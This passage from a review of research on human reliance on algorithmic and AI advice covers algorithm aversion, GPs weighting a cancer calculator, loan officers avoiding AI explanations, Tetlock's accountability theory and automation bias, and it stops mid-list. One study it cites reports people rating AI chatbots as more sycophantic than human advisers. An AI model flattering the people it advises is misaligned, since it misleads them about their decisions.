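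They also found that each extra point of perceived seriousness made a student about 3.9 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm. This result has the same weakness, because the seriousness ratings varied so much from one service to another. A better test would vary the harm within one service, for example by comparing scans for a minor illness with scans for a fatal one. Filiz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that varied how badly an algorithm's error would affect people, for example by wrongly denying them a job or a loan. Severity made no difference, but the study measured how much participants wanted the algorithm improved, and it didn't pay them for choosing well.

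People can also be reluctant to use a better AI system when nobody would come to harm. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), participants expressed little interest in AI help even after learning that language models had outperformed them on the same tasks. They were answering a survey and their choices had no consequences, but their answers fit the result for the trivial services, where 29 per cent of students still chose the human experts.

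### Doctors who keep the final say

The students had to hand the whole job to one adviser or the other, but a doctor with a risk calculator can keep her own estimate and decide how much to adjust it. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) studied this with 157 UK general practitioners (GPs) in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*. Each GP read 20 descriptions of hypothetical patients whose symptoms might point to bowel cancer and, for each, estimated how many of 100 such patients would have it. The GPs then saw the estimate from QCancer, an established calculator, and could revise their own.

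The GPs' mean WOA was high, at 0.54. On average, their first estimates were 16.5 percentage points away from the calculator's, and their final estimates were 6.4 points away. But they gave the calculator a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12 per cent of cases. They ignored it in 29 per cent and adopted its figure outright in 27 per cent. Himmelstein and Budescu described the same mix of rejecting, adopting and compromising.

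The seriousness of cancer may have contributed to the high average, but the experiment didn't include a minor illness for comparison, and the GPs received £60 whatever they answered. Most already thought well of cancer calculators, and they had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms. Even so, Pálfi and colleagues think the GPs gave this algorithm too little weight, since the best weight was probably close to 1.

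GPs may behave differently in a consultation than in the written cases. Pálfi and colleagues cite a study in which 15 GPs used QCancer with actors playing patients, and the experienced ones claimed to ignore it when it conflicted with their own judgment. In the written cases, GPs generally moved further when the disagreement was larger. Neither study shows whether GPs can recognise when the calculator is wrong, and they would learn little about this from ordinary practice, because each GP sees too few patients with possible cancer to judge the calculator's record.

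In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, palliative care professionals judged whether patients were about to die. They gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

This seems to contradict the MRI scenario, where 46 per cent of students chose doctors over a more accurate program. The participants were very different, which may be enough to explain it. But students who chose the program also left no doctor to read the scan, whereas clinicians who moved toward the algorithm's estimate still made the judgment themselves. Someone who believes that a person should decide matters of life and death can follow an algorithm closely and still hold that belief.

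### Loan officers who didn't want to know why

A decision-maker can also accept an algorithm's recommendation without asking what lies behind it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this using real loans from a private US lender. As Rand (2026) describes in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers. They reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. An AI put one applicant's chance of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could fund only the applicant the AI favoured, or override it and approve both. (The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* instead describes a single loan to allocate between the two.)

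Chan (2025) registered a plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, in which a participant's decision would determine what happened to real loan applicants if that participant's response was randomly selected. Half the participants would have a stake in repayment and half would not. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other received $1.00 if the borrower repaid.

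About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation of them. Those paid for repayment were more likely to ask for the scores and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem gives this as a relative increase of 19.5 per cent, which implies that avoidance rose from about 45 to 54 per cent. So many people skipped the explanation even when they had no money riding on the loan. (The Harvard Business School AI Institute's figure implies that about 55 per cent avoided it overall, so the two accounts probably average over different conditions.)

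When participants learned that the explanation might involve race and gender, those paid for repayment were about 10 points more likely than the others to skip it. This gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information. It also shrank when the explanation was presented as purely financial, but it is unclear by how much. An earlier abstract, quoted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), says that the effect "disappeared", while the later version says only that it "faded".

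Participants who learned that race and gender had raised an applicant's risk score were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. Altiorem puts the relative increase at 40.6 per cent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. Even with the explanation, most people apparently still followed the AI.

### How a stake can reduce scrutiny

In the earlier models of checking, higher stakes made people more willing to look for errors because they had more to lose from an error. Those models left out the possibility that people would rather not know the answer.

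Suppose a loan officer expects to earn an amount b more by following the AI than by overriding it. She would also give up an amount m to avoid knowingly taking part in discrimination. If an explanation reveals that the AI discriminates, she can override it and lose b, or follow it and bear the discomfort, m. She will choose whichever costs less. If she never looks, she keeps the money with a fairly clear conscience. With a probability p that the explanation reveals discrimination, looking therefore has an expected cost of

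p × the smaller of b and m

On a fixed bonus, b is zero, so looking costs her nothing because she can override the AI without losing any pay. If b is 20 cents, m is 30 cents and p is one half, looking costs her 10 cents. If b rises to 60 cents, looking costs her 15 cents. Raising b further adds nothing, because she would follow the AI anyway and the cost is all discomfort. This assumes that not looking spares her the guilt, which won't be true of everyone.

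The same bonus makes an accurate forecast of repayment more valuable, which explains why participants wanted the risk scores but not the reasons for them. (In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI was nearly always wrong, pay for accuracy made participants ask for advice less often.) Irlenbusch cites similar behaviour outside lending. Svirsky found that people may avoid learning the privacy consequences of a choice when knowing them would force an uncomfortable trade-off.

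Other people may not accept ignorance as an excuse. Chan let participants reduce the bonuses of others who had followed a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, the penalties were 51 per cent higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the recommendation.

Some of the avoidance may occur simply because people don't see how useful an explanation could be. Chan tested this in a second experiment, where participants predicted whether a borrower would repay and fairness was not at issue. For example, the AI might label a borrower high risk because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants could pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

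The explanation was now more valuable, because participants would know to distrust the high-risk label if the gap had caused it and would have more reason to believe it otherwise. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. This is a failure of contingent thinking, one of the errors that very high pay hardly reduced among the students in Nairobi. It also bears directly on discrimination, because participants undervalued information they could have used to decide when to follow the AI.

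Reading an explanation doesn't always help, however. Research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, reported in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), suggests that people may decide worse when an AI explains its recommendation than when it only gives one. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer can do more damage than the answer alone. But Chan's participants could have learned from an explanation which of an applicant's characteristics had raised the risk score, and they could not have learned that from the score alone.

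### Described harm and real harm

In the experiments on the six services and on cancer risk, a bad decision could not harm anyone. Chan's loans were real, but participants knew their choices might never take effect. Chan varied participants' pay but not the harm to applicants, so the results don't show whether people would look more closely if refusing a loan did more harm.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also used a decision with real consequences for others. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (too ready to please). Donations did not differ between the three groups, so people can evidently rate an AI adviser highly without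 it changing what they do for others. The study did not compare more and less serious needs, and a donation has no correct amount against which to measure discrimination.

Filiz and colleagues' finding that people turn away from algorithms when the consequences are grave therefore applies only to choosing an adviser for an imagined service. The palliative care trial gives no sign that clinicians discount algorithms in the same way when they weigh an estimate of approaching death. Reluctance to make full use of a better algorithm is more general. It appeared in both the students' choices and the GPs' weights, although the harm in both cases was only described. Decision-makers did avoid explanations when handling real loans, but their own bonus made them less willing to look, rather than the danger to the applicant.

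## How expecting to justify a decision changes thinking

Money and the risk of harm give a decision-maker a reason to care whether she is right. Accountability also gives her a reason to care what other people will think of her answer. The effects can differ. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports earlier findings that making a judgment more important increased overconfidence, while asking people to justify it reduced it.

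Most of the theory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later developed it with Jennifer Lerner. He assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer to think no harder than they must. How they respond to accountability then depends on whether they know their audience's view and whether they have already taken a position.

### Agreeing, self-criticism and bolstering

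If a decision-maker knows what her audience thinks and hasn't committed herself, the easiest way to win approval is to agree. Tetlock calls this strategic attitude shifting, although he told Government Executive (2017) that people often do it without realising. Some of these shifts last only while the audience is there, and then people return to their earlier view. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga gives the example of managers who must face the employees they rate and often rate them too highly.

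When a person expects to justify a decision to an audience whose view she doesn't know, she can't simply adopt that view. Instead, she practises pre-emptive self-criticism, looking for the flaws in her own reasoning before anyone else can point them out.

Once a decision maker has committed to a position, changing it may make her look weak. She therefore spends her effort finding reasons why she was right, which is called defensive bolstering. In a 1979 business simulation by Fox and Staw, participants put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

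Tetlock and colleagues tested all three responses in one experiment. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay confidential. The others expected to justify their answers to another participant in a taped discussion. The researchers described this partner as liberal or conservative, or gave no information about the partner's views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

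Two coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the writer considered only one side of the issue, 3 means she recognised more than one side, and 5 means she also worked out how the sides were related. Positions in the table are also on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more liberal views.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
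|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, those who knew their partner's political views moved toward those views, while those who didn't know them thought in more complex ways. Accountability made thinking simpler among people who had already stated a position.

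Two of the results surprised Tetlock and colleagues. They had expected people to agree with their audience almost automatically, but people shifted toward the audience's view only if they had time to write down their thoughts first. They seem to have tried to see the issue as their audience would, and partly persuaded themselves. The second surprise was that stating a position did not simplify people's thinking unless they expected to defend it. Bolstering occurred even though all the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify their views, so an early warning was not enough to prevent it.

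The rise from 1.56 to 2.05 is about 0.9 of a standard deviation, which is large compared with the differences between individuals. But a score of 2.05 is well short of clearly recognising two sides. The experiment shows that people thought in more complex ways, but it doesn't show that they reached better conclusions, because the question of the death penalty has no correct answer.

### When more careful thought helps

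Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect, and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking under these conditions:

- People learn that they will have to justify their judgment before they form it.
- They don't know what the audience thinks.
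- The audience wants an accurate answer and is reasonably well informed, so a plausible story won't be enough.
- People accept that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.
- The audience is more interested in how they reached the judgment than in the particular result.

In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence from a murder trial. Those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. The effect disappeared when people knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not when they found out afterwards. Knowing beforehand also improved their memory of the evidence. People who find out afterwards can reconsider their conclusion, but they have already read the later evidence with that conclusion in mind.

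Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, reported similar results from three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers. First impressions and numerical anchors both had more influence under time pressure and less when participants feared that others would evaluate their judgment. A recommendation at the top of a file is both the first piece of evidence an official reads and a possible anchor. If the results carry over to advice, an official who knows in advance that she must explain her decision should be less likely to let that recommendation affect how she reads the rest of the file.

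Some evidence also suggests that accountability makes people more accurate. In Tetlock and Kim (1987), *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, participants saw how real people had answered 16 questions from a personality test and predicted their other answers. Accountable participants predicted more accurately and had a more realistic idea of how often they were right. More complex thinking explained part of the improvement.

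Careful thought can't correct an error that people don't notice or don't know how to fix. Lassiter and Geers studied videotaped confessions, where the camera angle affects how voluntary a confession seems. Participants who were told they would have to justify their judgments to a trial judge examined the confession more thoroughly, but the camera angle still biased them. Lerner and Tetlock likewise expect accountability to do little about errors such as base-rate neglect, which come from not knowing a formal rule. Very high pay also did little to correct such errors in the Nairobi experiment.

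### Irrelevant facts gain weight too

More thought can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also received facts that had each been rated worthless for predicting grades by at least 80 per cent of students in a pretest, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated one person for more than two months.

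Other participants received additional useful facts, which either supported what Robert's study hours suggested or pointed the other way. Half of all participants expected a taped interview about how they had used the information, and the other half expected their answers to remain anonymous.

People predicted a high grade average when told only that Robert studied 31 hours, and a low one when told that he studied 3 hours. The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from the university's mean grade of 3.0.

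| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts made people predict a grade closer to the mean, which is called the dilution effect. These facts moved predictions 45 per cent of the way to the mean when people weren't accountable, and 82 per cent when they were. In a second scenario, where participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, the figures were 38 and 82 per cent.

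When the additional facts supported a high or low grade, accountable people made more extreme predictions than the others did, so they were not just being cautious. They seem to have tried harder to use every fact they were given, useful or not. One participant decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial.

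Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability made people use more information without making them better at telling which information was useful. Their figures suggest that it may even have made people worse at this. Without accountability, irrelevant facts left predictions 0.14 further from the mean than relevant facts that pointed the other way. With accountability, the difference was only 0.035. In the child-abuse scenario, it fell from 1.3 points to 0.2. But even without accountability, the facts pointing the other way had brought predictions close to the mean, leaving them little room to move further, and each average comes from only 20 people.

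Tetlock and Boettger also raise an objection to calling this an error. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in conversation, so participants could reasonably assume the researchers had included the facts for a reason. The instructions did say the information might not be useful, and that anyone who found it useless should predict 3.0. Still, the objection applies at least as much to advice, since people who offer an estimate normally imply that it is worth considering.

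### An estimate of 30 per cent and advice of 60

None of these experiments involved an adviser, so we have to infer what they imply about advice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a strike will close a port next month, and her adviser puts it at 60. If she didn't have to justify her answer, she would settle on 39, which is a weight of advice of 0.30. The figures below are invented, but they change in the directions Tetlock's theory predicts when she has to explain her answer to her director.

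| Situation | Final estimate | WOA |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the director expects the port to close | 54% | 0.80 |
| She knows the director doubts it | 27% | −0.10 |
| She doesn't know the director's view and hasn't committed herself | 45% | 0.50 |
| She has already circulated her estimate of 30% | 33% | 0.10 |

The weight she gives the advice depends on the director's view if she knows it. She will appear to rely heavily on the advice if the director expects the port to close and to reject it if the director doubts that, even though the quality of the advice is the same. Her use of advice improves only if the director is right about the port, or if she knows the director cares more about accuracy than about any particular answer.

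In Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from the account, research and creative departments of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Brown found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

An analyst who has already circulated her estimate will look for reasons to reject the adviser's estimate of 60. If the adviser had said 28, she would probably have welcomed it as confirmation. She treats advice differently depending on whether it agrees with her, not whether it is right. The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because it measured what people thought after taking a position and never gave them new evidence that might have changed their minds.

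If officials wrote down their own estimate before seeing the advice, there would be a record of whether the advice changed their minds, and their first view would be protected from the adviser's influence. In the 1989 experiment, people thought more simply after stating a position if they had signed their answers and expected to defend them, but not if they had answered in confidence. A private first estimate may therefore do little harm, but an official whose superiors will see her estimate could become reluctant to change it.

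Lerner and Tetlock would expect the analyst who doesn't know the director's view to think most carefully. She asks herself what could be wrong with her estimate of 30 per cent, and each flaw she finds makes her less sure of it. She then gives more weight to the obvious alternative, the adviser's 60 per cent. That is a useful correction if she had been discounting good advice because it wasn't her own.

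But the analyst's doubts help a poor adviser as much as a good one. If Yaniv is right that people can't see an adviser's reasons, she can criticise only her own reasons. She may also find it easier to tell the director that she took the advice into account than to explain why she ignored it.

The earlier example of good and poor sources shows how much less accurate this could make the decision-maker. The standard deviation was 10 for good sources, 40 for poor ones and 20 for her own estimates. The table gives her expected squared error for three ways of weighting the sources when half her advice comes from each kind.

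| Response | Weight on good source | Weight on poor source | Error with good source | Error with poor source | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 0.3 | 0.3 | 205 | 340 | 272.5 |
| Doubts only her own estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 125 | 500 | 312.5 |
| Also examines the sources | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 320 | 210 |

If accountability makes her doubt only herself, she does better with the good source but worse overall. If three quarters of her advice came from the good source, the same change would help her, reducing the average error from about 239 to 219. In neither case has she become any better at telling the sources apart. For that, she would have to question the adviser's estimate as hard as her own, and have something to examine when she does. (Experiments with automated advice test more directly whether accountable people do this.)

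The dilution effect could also make accountable people follow good advice less. If the briefing surrounds a sound estimate of 60 per cent with irrelevant detail about the port's history, an analyst who feels she must use all of it may shift her own estimate towards a more moderate figure.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Suppose the analyst settles on a 45 per cent chance that the port will close, and it stays open. Under outcome accountability, the director judges her by the outcome and may blame her for an unnecessary alarm. Under process accountability, the director asks what evidence she used and why she moved only halfway toward the adviser. Process accountability seems fairer for a single forecast, because even if 45 per cent is an excellent estimate, the port is more likely than not to stay open.

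In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared people who had to account for their decision process with people who had to account for the outcome. According to Sluga, the process group made more accurate probability judgments. The groups didn't differ in how much information they acquired, so the advantage probably came from how they used it. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people accountable for their process also put less additional money into a failing course of action than people accountable for the outcome.

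Sluga lists a dozen later studies on tasks such as negotiating, judging job candidates, funding projects and forecasting real events. With some exceptions, their results also favour process accountability. The reason is still unclear. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that people find it stressful to answer for results they can't fully control, but the only study Sluga knows of that measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. The idea that process accountability makes people think more deliberately has more support, though the evidence is mixed. One eye-tracking experiment found that process accountability made people search harder for information, which the 1996 study did not find.

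Process accountability can also backfire. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish between sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Sluga notes that people perform better under outcome accountability than under process accountability when the process standard is specific and doesn't suit the task. If an official's superiors regard following the forecasting tool as the proper procedure, she would have good reason to follow it even when she can see that it is wrong.

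### How well the findings have held up

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) summarised 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016 in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, the broadest survey of this research. They found that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but warned that the results don't always carry over to public administration.

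The number of experiments makes it hard to believe that accountability has no effect on judgment. The review is less informative about the size of the effects, because it describes the findings by theme and because successful experiments are generally more likely to be published than failures. Aleksovska and colleagues also searched for the words "accountability" and "experiment", so they may have missed studies that describe the same pressure only as a need to justify a decision.

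Attempts to reproduce individual results have had mixed success. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance ratings, partly supports Tetlock's account. In its experiment, ratings became less accurate when people knew their supervisor's view, as he would predict. But not knowing the supervisor's view did not produce the increase in complex thinking that he would also predict.

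Sluga reports that there are almost no independent replications of the comparison between process and outcome accountability. He also cites a failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues to reproduce Simonson and Staw's result on failing courses of action. That failure casts doubt on one of the two early results that favoured process accountability, although the later studies on other tasks also favour it.

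Another problem is that in some experiments the groups differed in more than the type of accountability. In some studies, participants in the outcome group had to write a report defending their result. In others, they explained nothing and were only told that they would be evaluated on how close they came to the best decision. Participants in the process group always had to explain themselves, so in the second kind of study the benefit of process accountability could come from having to explain anything at all. Some experiments also attached money to one kind of accountability but not the other.

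Process accountability therefore has a fairly consistent advantage across different tasks, but the size and cause of that advantage are uncertain. It is a reasonable default for a manager who wants people to weigh several pieces of evidence and has no fixed method for them to follow. Its effect on the use of advice is much less certain, because none of the tasks Sluga lists consists of deciding how far to follow an adviser's estimate. People who must explain how they used advice might examine it more closely, or they might only take more care to have a reason ready for whatever they did with it.

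## Accountability and reliance on automated advice

Researchers can use automated aids to test whether accountable people examine advice or only prepare a defence, because a computer can record what people check before they act. Much of the early research came from aviation. Flight computers had taken over tasks such as navigation and fault detection, and researchers suspected that pilots would stop watching their instruments once a computer was monitoring them too. They called this automation bias, which means using an automated cue in place of checking. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

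### Answering for accuracy in a simulated cockpit

The central experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), used a simulated flight task. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a study that used such a task and in which nobody was accountable. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and others when any of several gauges went into the red.

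Half the students had an automated monitor that told them when something needed doing and what to do. The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events. The monitor gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
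| Monitor right (88): correct responses | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Monitor silent (6): events missed | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Monitor wrong (6): instructions followed | 3.9 | – |
| All 100: correct responses | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The monitor helped overall, as students who had it got about eleven more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. But they followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although accurate instruments were on the same screen. They did so even though they underestimated the monitor's reliability, which they put at about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94.

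In the accountability experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for another part of the task, such as speed. Participants accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't reduce these errors. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) attribute the improvement to more careful thought and more checking of the aid's recommendations.

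Accountability gave people a reason to check the automated advice only when they were judged on accuracy, because checking the instruments took time and attention away from other things. Someone judged on speed does better to press the button as soon as the monitor prompts her, without looking at the gauge first. Someone judged on how well she follows the target does better to keep her eyes on it and leave the gauges to the computer.

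The fall in both kinds of error suggests that participants checked the instruments and didn't just distrust the monitor. Refusing its instructions would have prevented commission errors, but people had to read the instruments to notice a problem the monitor had missed. Reading them would also have confirmed the monitor's correct instructions, so participants probably got better at telling its good advice from its bad. However, errors made when an aid fails can't show whether people also rejected some of its good advice.

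This study tested older automation under conditions that made checking unusually effective. The monitor gave simple instructions, and participants could compare each one with an instrument that was never wrong. Once accountability led them to check, they knew what to do. Someone who receives an AI system's forecast of next year's unemployment can't yet compare it with the actual figure.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Accountability for accuracy should help with the weak form because it gives people a reason to look at the evidence. It may help less when people have already seen the evidence and believe the system is more reliable.

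### Pilots who already felt responsible

Professional pilots responded to accountability differently from students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), by the same research group, reports a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots.

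The pattern among the pilots comes from a comparison that the researchers made afterwards, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The experimenters' instructions probably had no effect because airline pilots already answer to their employer, a regulator and their passengers, and an experimenter's request to justify a simulated flight adds little to that.

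Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the researchers had explained automation bias to them and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

Later studies have been small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students searched images for enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountable students may have become better at resisting the worse aid's bad advice, or they may have done worse with the better aid, so this result alone isn't evidence that accountability helped them tell good advice from bad.

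In a 2019 thesis, Wilkins questioned whether older findings on accountability apply to current automation. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, then studied 40 people in a joint task with an AI system. Accountability made people share more resources, but the study tested cooperation rather than their use of advice.

### A legal duty to check job applicants

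Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability in a setting closer to an official's work. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to imagine working in personnel. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated how suitable each applicant was. The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening an applicant's profile.

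One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The responsibility group read that, under the European Union's data protection law, applicants have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The instructions said that participants therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. (The researchers never asked those questions.)

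| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsibility group didn't check significantly more, or choose better applicants, than the group with basic instructions. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking but didn't significantly improve the choices. People who had read it still rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did, so the warning may have made them more satisfied with their decisions.

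The experiment can't rule out a useful effect of responsibility. For the first job, the 95 per cent interval for the effect on the number of detailed pages viewed runs from about 4 fewer to 8 more, so responsibility could have nearly doubled the checking. The choices also had little room to improve, because every group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues excluded four people who had worked unusually fast in both tasks, which is a normal way to remove careless participants but may also have removed people who accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking.

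It is unclear how accountable the responsibility group felt. Its members agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law (3.5 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But only their instructions had mentioned the law, so they might have agreed more strongly even if those instructions had hardly affected them.

The results may differ from those of the flight experiment because participants only had to choose applicants, with ten minutes for each job. In the simulator, people had to take their eyes off a moving target to check a gauge. Accountability for accuracy may help most when other work competes with checking, as it does in most offices.

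### Process or outcome

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have failed because they made people responsible for the outcome rather than the process. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the researchers also told participants in the same instructions that they would be asked about their reasoning.

Outcome accountability can also work better than process accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, more than a thousand people made forecasts in a ten-month tournament. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their outcomes, both, or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate, and those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, by a gap that grew over time. People who answered for their process were better at sharing what they knew, which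 made observers more accurate.

The growing gap suggests that outcome accountability helps when people can learn from their results. A forecaster who is accountable for outcomes has a reason to drop a method that keeps failing, even if it looks respectable. Participants cannot learn this way in a single experimental session without feedback, like the hiring task.

None of the forecasters had an AI adviser, so the tournament shows how accountability affects accuracy but not whether it makes people better at choosing which advice to follow. If the findings apply to AI advice, an official who sees the results of dozens of AI-assisted forecasts should benefit more from outcome accountability than one who makes a single decision and waits five years for the result. Holding staff accountable for both process and outcomes might suit an organisation that also wants them to learn from one another.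 In the tournament, forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and better at sharing knowledge than those accountable only for outcomes.

### Holding the AI responsible

People may check an AI's advice less if they think the AI is responsible for the result. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and then decided. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right exactly half the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing.

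This design can measure how well participants told right advice from wrong, because Matschak and colleagues counted separately how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. On average, participants changed 0.6 of their twelve answers from wrong to right and 1.0 from right to wrong. This doesn't mean they preferred wrong advice, because they may have had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If their first answers were right 62 per cent of the time and the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs, they would have followed right and wrong advice equally often, in about 27 per cent of disagreements.

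After the task, participants rated how responsible the AI was for the results. In the statistical model, those who held it more responsible were more likely to follow it to a wrong answer (coefficient 0.327, p < 0.001). The link with following it to a right answer was weaker and not statistically significant (0.125, p = 0.126). Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so increase overreliance without a matching increase in useful corrections.

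The data support a more modest conclusion, that people who held the AI more responsible seem to have followed its advice more in general. Before the model adjusts for other ratings, holding the AI responsible correlates with switching to both wrong advice (0.32) and right advice (0.19). With 200 people, a correlation of 0.19 is unlikely to be due to chance. The study doesn't test whether the two correlations differ from each other.

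Following the AI's advice could also have led participants to hold it responsible, rather than the other way round. One of the statements they rated described the result as the AI's responsibility or contribution, and someone who had just adopted several of the AI's answers could agree simply because that was true. The researchers varied only whether participants saw explanations, which was not significantly correlated with holding the AI responsible (0.10) or with following wrong advice (0.11).

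Matschak and colleagues recommend reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify changing their minds to agree with the AI. These are reasonable ideas to test, but their experiment didn't make anyone accountable, and an instruction similar to the reminder had no clear effect in the hiring experiment.

### Oversight of the adviser

Employers can also make someone answerable for the AI itself. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered two experiments on this, each with about 400 participants in five groups. Participants forecast product demand from two pieces of numerical information and, except for one group in the first experiment, also receive an AI forecast. The researchers vary what they tell participants about the AI's development and reliability. They also vary whether the participant or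 an outside Analytics Team, which monitors and corrects the AI, is responsible for its errors.

Their second experiment separates three things that such a team might change:

- Liability is who bears the blame for an error.
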